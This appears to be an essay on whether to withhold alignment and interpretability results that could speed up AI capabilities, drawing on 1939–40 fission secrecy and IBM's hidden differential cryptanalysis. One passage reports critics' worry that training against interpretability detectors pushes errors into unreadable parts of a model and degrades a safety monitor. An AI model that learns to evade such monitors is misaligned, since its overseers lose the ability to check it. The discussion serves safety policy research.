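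Stephen Casper, one of the researchers they consulted, pointed out that techniques for making a model interpretable often make it perform worse. This was still largely true in 2026, when *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to apply interpretability, reported that models built to be transparent typically do less well than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Interpretability research is more likely to advance capabilities through what people learn by studying ordinary models.

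### From induction heads to new designs

The clearest documented example began with a finding by researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word of a text with the words before it. In 2022 the Anthropic team described "induction heads", small groups of attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Curie" the next time it reaches "Marie". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the discovery a landmark in transformer interpretability. The heads form at the stage of training when the model becomes much better at learning from examples in its prompt.

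Attention takes a lot of compute on long texts, because doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this by carrying forward a running summary of the text, but they were worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues used the Anthropic finding to work out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They gave small models two artificial tasks: recalling what had followed a special symbol, as an induction head does, and recalling which value belonged to which key. Existing state-space models did badly, so the team designed a new one, H3, to store earlier words and compare them across the text.

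| Design | Induction task, % correct | Recall task, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (earlier state-space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state-space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3's designers learned from interpretability research which ability was missing. Their model closed most of the gap with transformers in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. A version that kept two layers of attention beat transformers, with a perplexity of 19.6.

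Poli, Massaroli and colleagues extended the approach in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), choosing test tasks that they describe as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. Their design, Hyena, matched the performance of a 335-million-parameter transformer with 20% less training computation. On passages of about 64,000 words or word fragments, its core operation ran a hundred times faster than an optimised version of attention. *Zoology* (2023) calls this way of working "mechanistic design".

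According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, H3 was the first such model to close most of the gap with attention on language, but within about a year designers had replaced its fixed construction with one that adapts to the input. The Anthropic finding contributed to one step in a long series, and many of the other steps came from other work.

The practice continued with *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba that combined full attention with a kind that takes less computation. Most such hybrids choose the kind of attention layer by layer. The Alibaba team instead used interpretability methods to find the individual attention heads that matter for retrieving facts from a long text, and kept full attention only in those. With full attention in one head out of eight, their model matched the long-text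 performance of a hybrid that used it in one layer out of four. Their best model improved on its starting point by more than 69% in tests of finding a hidden fact in a very long text, but this is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability because the team had also tuned the training data and settings.

The models built with the new designs in these papers were small. The largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters, Hyena's language models had fewer than one billion, and the Alibaba team started from a model with 1.7 billion. The papers credit interpretability for real capability gains, but these gains are not evidence that interpretability has changed the pace of progress in the most advanced systems.

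Interpretability has also begun to influence training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports some initial success in using a model's internal signals to improve reinforcement learning, but says the main challenge is still to turn such insights into better algorithms systematically. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to replace trial and error with what it calls "intentional design". In *Features as Rewards*, the first demonstration of the idea, a simple detector uses the model's internal signals to estimate how likely a claim is to be true, and training rewards the model accordingly. Goodfire reports that the model made up fewer facts, with no unwanted changes elsewhere, and that the detector still worked as a monitor after training.

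Critics in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* doubt that the detector would stay reliable. They argue that training against what people can read inside a model pushes the problem into the parts they cannot read. Goodfire's result with its own detector is some evidence against this, but only for one kind of error. If the critics are right about more capable models, a company could use the technique to improve its product and lose a safety check. Hobbhahn and Chan had a similar fear about published tests.

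### Soares's warning

Nate Soares supports interpretability research but thinks it could become dangerous if it succeeds. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that a field good enough to make a real difference to safety would find major capability improvements before it solved the safety problem, so researchers would need to start working in private before that happened. He added that people who want secrecy should first target open capability research, which does the same damage more directly.

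One commenter replied that Soares had pictured interpretability as a series of insights, when much of its value lies in tools. Software libraries improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small corrections, and a closed group cannot reproduce that. In a hypothetical trade, the commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone who built a model could look inside it and routinely did so. The distinction between insights and tools matters for publication because a small group can work on an insight in private with moderate drawbacks, but a tool that only the group may use protects few people, since others build most models.

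Another commenter suggested that the danger could grow as models become larger. Designers have mostly improved models by trying changes and keeping the ones that worked. Each trial costs more with a larger model, which gives them more reason to look to interpretability for ideas.

### Small average effects and rare large ones

Christiano expects incidental progress from safety research to be a small part of total progress. Hobbhahn and Chan stress that a few findings account for most of the impact in both alignment and capabilities. Both views can be right, because the typical alignment paper may add almost nothing to the far larger capabilities effort while one paper in a thousand adds more than all the others combined. A researcher who has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

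If the effects are distributed this way, a general policy of secrecy would be wasteful, because it would hold back hundreds of harmless results for every dangerous one. Screening for the exceptions makes more sense, if someone can recognise them in time. RLHF is a discouraging example, because its early results, years before ChatGPT, looked like a method for training simulated robots and video-game players. Christiano's critic recalled that people who worked on the method had thought it unlikely to remove a commercial bottleneck, partly because capability researchers would otherwise have been working on it already. The induction-head finding was easier to suspect, since it described how an important part of every transformer works, but it was also among the most useful results for other interpretability researchers, who would have lost a great deal if screening by importance had held it back.

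### When the same laboratory endangers and protects

The offence-defence framework is easiest to apply when attackers and defenders are different people. In 1939, for example, nobody's safety depended on German laboratories receiving fission results. In alignment, the companies that could use a result to build more powerful systems sooner are often the ones that must apply it to make those systems safe. An alignment method cannot protect anyone from a leading company's models if that company never learns of it.

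RLHF shows how little a lab can achieve by withholding a method that it uses in its own products. OpenAI developed RLHF as alignment research and then sold products based on it. If OpenAI had kept the InstructGPT paper private, competitors might have taken longer to build good chatbots, and their models would have followed instructions less reliably in the meantime. But OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT, and its critics blamed that release for the race.

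This harm is also harder to see than the harm from a weapon, because capability growth speeds up through many small contributions rather than a single event. Even after ChatGPT's effects were visible, two well-informed people's estimates of how much it had accelerated capability growth ranged from one week to sixteen weeks. A researcher deciding whether to publish must estimate the effect in advance, usually for far more obscure work. An alignment method can also do harm without adding any capability, if a company mistakes a partial solution for a complete one and releases a dangerous system with more confidence.

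For alignment research, the first condition depends on what the same few companies would do with a result. It is most likely to hold for a finding that makes any model cheaper or more powerful and that safety teams don't need, such as an efficient new design discovered while studying attention. It is least likely to hold for a method like human-feedback training, which protects people only if developers adopt it. Foundational interpretability results are harder to judge, because a company could use the same insight to inspect its current model and to design a more powerful one.

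## Getting every potential publisher to agree: nuclear fission, 1939–1940

The second condition for withholding a result is that everyone else who could publish it also stays silent. Nuclear physicists failed to meet this condition in the spring of 1939 but met it a year later, when they needed agreement only within the United States.

### Why the number of neutrons mattered

News of fission reached most physicists in January 1939. A neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus in two, which releases energy. One split releases far too little energy to be useful. But if the splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, these can split other nuclei and may start a chain reaction.

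Many neutrons cause no further fission because they escape from the uranium or get absorbed by other nuclei. Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction f of them cause another fission. Each fission then leads to ν × f more. The chain dies out if that product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. To keep the chain going, at least half of the neutrons must split another nucleus if each fission releases two, but only about 29% if it releases 3.5.

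Knowing how many neutrons fission released was therefore much more useful than knowing that it released some. In March 1939 the group at Columbia University in New York, which included Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The next month Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris estimated between three and four. The true value is about 2.5.

Nobody could have kept the idea of a chain reaction secret for long. According to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week. Measuring the neutrons released by fission was harder to repeat, because it took a powerful radioactive source and some ingenuity to distinguish the few new neutrons from the many that had caused the fissions. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were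 then doing this kind of experiment, although both believed they had competitors everywhere.

### Szilard's patent and his first letter

Szilard had thought about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a reaction that could sustain one. In 1935, while he was seeking the patent that the Admiralty later kept secret, he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unimpressed, because they thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and suspected he wanted the patent for money.

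Secrecy may not have been Szilard's main reason for the patent either. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says that Szilard hoped to interest the British authorities in funding the research and never expected a patent to stop the Germans. Grace also wrote a longer study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New report*, she found his purpose unclear and concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

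After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried to persuade Fermi to keep related work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely, and Szilard later recalled Fermi putting the chance at 10%. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot, saying he only wanted Joliot to understand a cable he might have to send in some weeks. He warned that if fission released enough neutrons, it might lead to bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Some physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject, he wrote, but they had reached no conclusion. He hoped fission would release too few neutrons for this to be a concern.

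Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help for a refugee scientist. He said nothing about secrecy, so the French had good reason to think he would publish as soon as he could. When weeks went by without a cable from Szilard, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

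### The Columbia papers and the cables to Paris

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he agreed to follow the majority and arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

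Then they learned of the French report. Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, and that Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results if the Americans kept withholding theirs, because otherwise they could read his work without him being able to read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist who ran the department.

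While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends recruited other laboratories. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled his friend Halban the plan to delay printing and circulate manuscripts privately. He also cabled Patrick Blackett in Britain, who promised support along with John Cockcroft, another leading British physicist. Both expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along and drafted instructions to his institute in Copenhagen. A team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, could put other authors in touch with the organisers. By early April the French were the main group that had not yet agreed.

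### Why Joliot published

The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had received Szilard's letter but not the cable he had promised. They had since learned of a 24 February release from Science Service, an American science news agency, reporting that the Carnegie team had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which appear some seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. A second release, in March, mistakenly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie one. To the French, it looked as if the Americans were asking for secrecy while telling newspapers that they had made the discovery first.

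Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie result was harmless and that the team had now agreed to cooperate. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish.

Weart collected several other reasons that the French physicists later recalled. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team thought that a bomb was many years away but that industrial nuclear power would come much sooner, and that they might struggle to fund that work if rivals published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to such an unprecedented pact, especially since, as far as they knew, only two Central European refugees were behind it. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible coming from Fermi or Bohr. They also thought that copies of the manuscripts would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union even if all the laboratories complied.

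Joliot gave fewer reasons in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He agreed with the principle of a pact but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He added that journals and newspapers had already explained what fission might mean for energy, and said he had no other reasons. He did not mention money or credit, but a scientist might well leave those out of a letter to a rival.

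Some of the obstacles were avoidable. If Szilard had made a plain request in February, ideally with Fermi's signature, the French would have known about the plan before they published anything. Convincing them that everyone else would comply would have been much harder. Pegram soon decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia published its papers. According to Szilard, Pegram was partly misled by a report that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results, which seemed to show that the secret was out. Szilard had told the physicist himself, on a promise of secrecy.

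### What followed the April paper

*Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April 1939. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986) describes how scientists in several countries wrote to their governments about it within days. On 24 April two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, told the German War Office that fission might provide an explosive. A professor at Göttingen wrote to the education ministry, which held a conference on 29 April and decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany. When war broke out, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted solely to the military uses of fission.

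In Britain the physicist George Thomson alerted the government, and by 26 April a minister was asking colleagues to secure Belgian uranium. The evidence for the Soviet Union is weaker. Weart says only that the French work may have helped start nuclear energy research there.

It is less clear how much time silence would have gained. Newspapers were already discussing atomic explosions. In June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a review of fission research from around the world, concluding that a large enough mass of uranium should explode violently. The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who edited the magazine *Discovery*, argued that building a bomb posed no ethical problem because there was no secret, as every large laboratory would get the same results. Another laboratory would probably have measured the neutrons before long. But the French figure gave scientists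 a reason to approach their governments the month it was published, and because it was too high, it made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

### How American physicists stopped publishing in 1940

In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot again. He regretted that physicists had no common policy, but thought "the really dangerous questions" had not yet come up. If they did, he believed, it might still be possible to stop certain kinds of publication as a second line of defence.

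When war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard completed a paper with detailed calculations suggesting that a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction under control, would probably work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal not to print it until further notice. In April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof.

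The US government left the matter to the scientists. Szilard had asked its new uranium committee to do something about secrecy, and proposed extra pay for physicists who had not yet established a reputation, since they would lose more by not publishing. At a committee meeting in late April, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt was needed.

Meanwhile, Anderson and Fermi had been testing carbon as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. They found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, as a good moderator must. When Szilard suggested keeping the absorption figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram now took Szilard's side and asked Fermi not to publish.

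In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied an official secrecy scheme that did not yet exist, and persuaded Turner to delay publication.

One important result was still published. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen any connection between their work and fission research. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped win support for a formal system.

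Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already setting up a system for reviewing fission papers. He had argued for censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers related to fission before printing them. His committee circulated each paper by mail, cleared the harmless ones for publication and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission.

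Breit had a much easier task than Szilard had faced in 1939. The countries at war had already stopped publishing, and France was collapsing, so he mainly needed Americans to agree. Most of their important papers went through Tate's office, where editors could catch a sensitive paper even if its authors had never heard of the scheme. The request also came from a committee of the National Academy rather than from a few refugees. The war had also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

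In Britain that spring, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than previously thought. They sent the government a secret memorandum instead of publishing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson brought up their choice in 2026 when discussing quantum attacks on encryption.

### Credit for withheld work

Breit also told authors who withheld papers that he expected to publish them eventually, with the original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This partly answered Joliot's worry about being overtaken, since a researcher who delayed publication could still prove who had been first.

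Physicists who withheld their papers eventually got credit. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes what happened to two letters on plutonium that Glenn Seaborg and colleagues submitted in early 1941. In March 1946 Tate prepared 18 withheld letters and articles and asked Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, whether to print them. Condon replied that further delay would only hold back research. Tate also consulted Richard Tolman, who had overseen declassification for the wartime bomb project. Tolman thought the papers belonged to their authors, who had no legal duty to ask anyone, but that checking would be prudent. Many of the papers appeared that April, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

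Waiting five years to publish did not keep them from winning the Nobel Prize, but few withheld results are as important as a new element. A submission date that becomes public only after the war is less help to a student looking for a first job. Authors also could not know how long they would have to wait. By the time their papers came out, the Smyth Report, the US government's account of the bomb project, had already described much of the work.

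### Whether silence about carbon misled Germany

Weart suggests that withholding the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists made their own measurements, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, similarly reports that Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured how far neutrons spread through graphite, a form of carbon, and got about 35 centimetres instead of the correct 50. Germany then gave up on graphite as a moderator.

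A team led by Patrick Park at Princeton disputes this account. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) reports that Fermi and Bothe both used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, so neither man's results are reliable as they stand. Bothe was still right that German graphite was too impure to use. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, EPJ's summary of the team's work, adds that Fermi's own tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's. The Americans succeeded with graphite only after finding an exceptionally pure raw material in Pennsylvania later that year.

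If Park's team is right, German physicists who read Fermi's 1940 figure would still have lacked suitable graphite. The figure might have encouraged them to look for some, so silence could still have helped, but it would not have been decisive. Publication also does not always give a secret away, since someone still has to notice the information and see why it matters. Ord reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. The neptunium letter also had little effect. Soviet scientists used it only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium.

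British scientists also dismissed graphite after a faulty measurement, until the Americans told them about the mistake. Withholding a result can therefore mislead allies too, unless someone makes sure they receive it. According to MIRI, Germany's programme was far behind for unrelated reasons. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the programme on average across the ways events might have gone, but may have made little difference to what actually happened.

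### Silence as a signal

When well-known researchers stop publishing on a promising subject, outsiders may guess why. The usual example is the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who is said to have looked through foreign journals in early 1942, found that articles on fission had stopped and that leading American physicists were no longer publishing, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. He then wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

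Ord tells a version of this story without naming Flerov and dates the discovery to 1940, citing a general history of the bomb rather than a Soviet document. That date seems too early, because Breit's system began only that summer and a reader would have needed months to distinguish a ban from a lull. The story is good evidence that an expert could draw the inference, but weaker evidence that the silence changed Soviet policy, since Soviet spies were also reporting on British work by 1942.

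Ord gives another example from after the war. The first edition of the Smyth Report included, by mistake, a sentence about a technical problem with reactors. The editors removed it from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

Breit's committee slightly reduced the risk that silence would attract attention by approving harmless fission papers for publication. An AI company could likewise keep publishing routine alignment work while withholding an important result. But it would be hard to hide that a whole team had stopped publishing if it had previously published every few months.

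### The unilateralist's curse

The failure of 1939 is an example of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose N groups have the same result, and each independently publishes it with probability p. The probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.1, the chance of a leak is 27% with three groups (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271) and 88% with twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.878). The table also shows the chances for far more reliable groups.

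| Groups that hold the result | Chance of a leak if p = 0.1 | Chance of a leak if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 7 | 52% | 7% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

Szilard and his friends were trying to coordinate roughly seven groups. Even if each had independently been 90% likely to comply, there would have been about an even chance that at least one would publish. In fact, the groups influenced one another, which made matters worse. The French expected Fermi to publish, and Fermi wanted to publish once the French had done so. Breit's committee helped because it replaced many separate decisions with one.

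The "curse" arises from honest mistakes. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly overrates the benefits of publishing, even if their average judgment is sound. That explanation only partly fits Joliot. He thought a bomb was far off, but so did Fermi and Bohr, who were willing to go along with the others. Fermi's promise to follow the majority is close to the norm that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Joliot was less able to follow that norm because he could not tell what the majority wanted. Weisskopf had cabled the French that the American authors had delayed their papers and that he was approaching the British, but the British had not yet answered.

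### Who would have to agree about alignment

The number of people who would have to agree today depends on the result. If finding it requires studying the largest AI systems, a handful of companies in the United States and China may be the only potential publishers. If a student could find it using a small model on a university computer, there may be thousands. Many alignment results can be found that way, at least once someone has had the idea.

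No editor today is in Tate's position, because researchers can put a paper, a forum post or code online within minutes, before any journal or conference has seen it. Company publication reviews are the closest equivalent, since one decision can cover hundreds of employees. But employees change jobs, and each one who leaves knowing a withheld result becomes another person who has to stay silent.

AI researchers also lack a shared adversary. Ord points out that the world is not on the brink of total war and that companies and open academic groups, rather than national programmes, may develop new technologies. American and Chinese laboratories may worry about each other, but both also worry about competitors at home. An alliance against outsiders would be useful only if they could not soon get the result themselves, and the rivals of leading AI companies are often only months behind.

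American physicists withheld fission results to keep them from Germany, while using those results to build their own bomb. This made sense if the main danger was a German bomb. A similar pact among AI companies would do nothing about the capability side effects of alignment research within those companies.

Something other than war would therefore have to persuade researchers to cooperate. A serious AI accident might persuade them, as the fall of France helped Breit, but some of the harm would already have happened, and companies might disagree about the accident's cause. Governments or funders could also require review before publication, though a legal requirement would no longer be self-censorship.

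Self-interest could be a better substitute. Szilard thought Joliot would eventually give in because he would lose access to American results. Nobody tested this, since Columbia published almost at once. AI companies could try a similar arrangement, sharing restricted alignment results only with members that keep them private. It would work only if the shared results were worth more to each company than the credit, recruits and goodwill it could gain by publishing. A trusted body could also record the date of each withheld result, as Breit promised to do, so that researchers could prove they were first without rushing to publish.

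Grace studied Szilard to see whether his experience held lessons for advanced AI. AI Impacts, a research group that uses her work, considers his secrecy efforts a reasonably good parallel to early work on AI risk, because he acted against an unfamiliar danger before most experts took it seriously. People who do this have trouble persuading others. Wellerstein told Grace that physicists in the mid-1930s had good reason to see Szilard as something of a crank, since many of his ideas were wrong and he had no experimental support for the rest. Alignment researchers who ask others to keep quiet about a speculative danger may also be dismissed as cranks, in some cases with good reason.

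Wellerstein regards the secrecy campaign as Szilard's most important contribution, even though it failed in 1939. It got physicists thinking about security and led to their first serious system for reviewing publications. Government officials gradually took over that system, followed by the army. The physicists who started it had expected the secrecy to be temporary, but much of it became permanent. A failed attempt at restraint in AI could also make a later attempt easier, and researchers who begin such restraint may not be able to decide when it ends.

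## Keeping a method unknown for sixteen years: IBM and differential cryptanalysis

The third condition for withholding a result is that others are slow to rediscover it. In 1939, the Paris and Columbia physicists made the same discovery only days apart. IBM's cipher designers, however, kept a code-breaking method called differential cryptanalysis secret from at least 1974 until outsiders published it in 1990. Meanwhile, others designed ciphers without knowing about the method, and many of those ciphers were weak.

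### How the Data Encryption Standard works

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explains that a thief who tapped the line could otherwise record the message authorising a payment and replay it until the machine was empty. The US National Bureau of Standards also wanted a cipher for sensitive but unclassified data. IBM submitted one, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

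DES is a block cipher. It uses a secret key to scramble a message in blocks of 64 bits, each long enough for eight characters, and anyone with the same key can reverse the process. The key has 56 bits. The Bureau published every step of the procedure, so an attacker who wanted to read a message would lack only the key.

DES splits each block into two halves and then works through sixteen rounds. In each round it scrambles one half with part of the key, uses the result to alter the other half, and swaps the two. The scrambling has four steps:

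1. Expand the 32 bits of the half-block to 48 by using some of them twice.
2. Combine them with 48 bits of the key by "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ.
3. Feed the result, six bits at a time, into eight substitution tables called S-boxes. Each one looks up its six bits and returns four.
4. Rearrange the 32 bits that come out, so that each S-box influences several others in the next round.

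Without the S-boxes, an analyst could describe the whole cipher with linear equations and solve them for the key. The strength of DES therefore depends on the numbers in these tables. The Bureau published all the numbers, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen them.

### How differential cryptanalysis works

Someone who has a message and its encrypted form cannot trace the message far through the rounds, because unknown key bits enter at every round. Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by tracing the difference between two messages instead.

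Take the short messages 1011 and 0010. Their XOR, which marks the places where they differ, is 1001. Combining each message with the key 0110 gives 1101 and 0100, which also differ by 1001. Any other key would give the same difference, because the key cancels out:

(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

Here m and m′ are the messages, k is the key and ⊕ is XOR. The analyst therefore knows the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key.

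The S-box then changes the difference in a way that does depend on the key, but some outcomes are more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example, the difference 110100 enters the first S-box. The 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs with that difference. Only eight of the sixteen possible output differences occur, and one of them, 0010, comes from 8 of the 32 pairs, compared with two if all sixteen were equally common. An analyst who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

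That output difference feeds into the next round, where the analyst bets again. A pattern that runs through the whole cipher holds only if every bet succeeds, so its probability is roughly the product of the separate probabilities. In the most promising pattern for DES, a difference enters three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in the rounds between. The chance that all three behave as the analyst hopes is

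7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234

In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, Biham and Shamir (1993) handled the first round and the last two separately, so the pattern has to succeed only six times. The probability of that is (1/234)⁶, or about 1 in 2^47.2. When a pair of messages follows the pattern, the analyst can work out which keys are consistent with it and test them.

The attack needs about 2^47.2 (160 trillion) chosen messages, and there are about 450 times as many possible keys (2^56). Coppersmith regards the attack as infeasible in practice and considers this comparison misleading, because an attacker can try keys on his own computers but has to get a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt every chosen message.

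IBM had planned for this. One of its design rules was that, for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 pairs could produce the same output difference, so the example above is at the limit. Other rules forced differences to spread to more S-boxes, which lowered the attacker's chance of success because more predictions had to hold at once. The designers also knew that the pattern with three neighbouring S-boxes was dangerous, and arranged the tables to make it as unlikely as they could.

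### From IBM's discovery to its disclosure

IBM internally called the method the "T attack". After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept the method secret. It also kept the design rules secret, because explaining the S-boxes would have revealed the method. Coppersmith explains that the method worked against many ciphers, and that publishing it would have reduced America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

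It is not certain who found the method first. Konheim, who was one of the managers of IBM's researchers, credits them in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES*, instead credits the NSA with the changes that strengthened DES. IBM's chief designer, Walter Tuchman, told a public workshop that he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not known about before, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history from the Bureau's successor, NIST. The NSA may have told him about it. If IBM and the NSA found the method independently, one of them had rediscovered it by 1974, even though neither had published it.

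Outsiders took much longer, probably because there were so few of them. Schneier recalls that in the early 1970s no professors taught cryptography and no conferences discussed it. Even in 1982 the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

Then several people found the method within about two years. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke an early version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, by comparing the encryptions of related messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, in Israel, began working on the method the same year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES at a conference without revealing how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in a paper that needed only 20 chosen messages to break the version of FEAL den Boer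 had broken. Papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

Biham and Shamir's first attack was faster than trying every key for versions of DES with up to fifteen rounds, one fewer than the standard uses. In the abstract of *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1991), they drew attention to the "crucial role of the (unpublished) design rules". They could see that someone had chosen the S-boxes well, though they had not yet heard from IBM.

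Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir that IBM had already known about differential cryptanalysis shortly before their book went to press, and he published the DES design rules in 1994. In the book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) count eighteen years of secrecy rather than sixteen because IBM stayed silent for about two years after the method was rediscovered. When they asked Coppersmith whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to answer.

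The NSA's lead over outsiders later became much shorter. Schneier writes that in 1999 academics found a weakness in SHA, another NSA design, that the agency claimed to have discovered only four years earlier.

### Ciphers built without the method

People benefited from IBM's discovery even while it was secret. Banks that used DES were protected against differential cryptanalysis years before they could have heard of it. The benefit to American intelligence is harder to establish. The NSA may have used the method to read foreign messages, but Coppersmith gives no example.

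People who designed their own ciphers had no such protection. Biham and Shamir tried the method on several ciphers and on hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint:

| Design | What the attack needed |
|---|---|
| DES | 2^47 chosen messages (about 140 trillion) |
| DES with its S-boxes in a particular different order | 2^38 chosen messages (about 275 billion) |
| Khafre, 16 rounds | About 1,500 encryptions and an hour on a personal computer |
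| FEAL-8 | About 128 chosen messages |
| GDES, a variant of DES meant to be faster | 6 encryptions and less than 0.2 seconds |
| Snefru, two-pass version (a hash function) | Less than three minutes on a personal computer |

These designers were competent. Ralph Merkle, who designed Khafre and Snefru, had belonged to a group that worked out several of DES's design rules from the published tables in 1976, but he did not learn from them what attack the rules were meant to stop. FEAL's designers had described their cipher as better than DES in several respects.

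The later history of FEAL gives some support to the inference that cipher designers would have built stronger ciphers if IBM had published. After Biham and Shamir broke the eight-round version, FEAL's designers released one that could have any even number of rounds. The attack needed about 128 chosen messages for eight rounds, 2^29 for sixteen and 2^60 for thirty. Designers who knew about the method could therefore protect a cipher by adding rounds, although this made it slower. According to *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000), designers of the finalists in the contest to replace DES often chose their operations and number of rounds with such attacks in mind.

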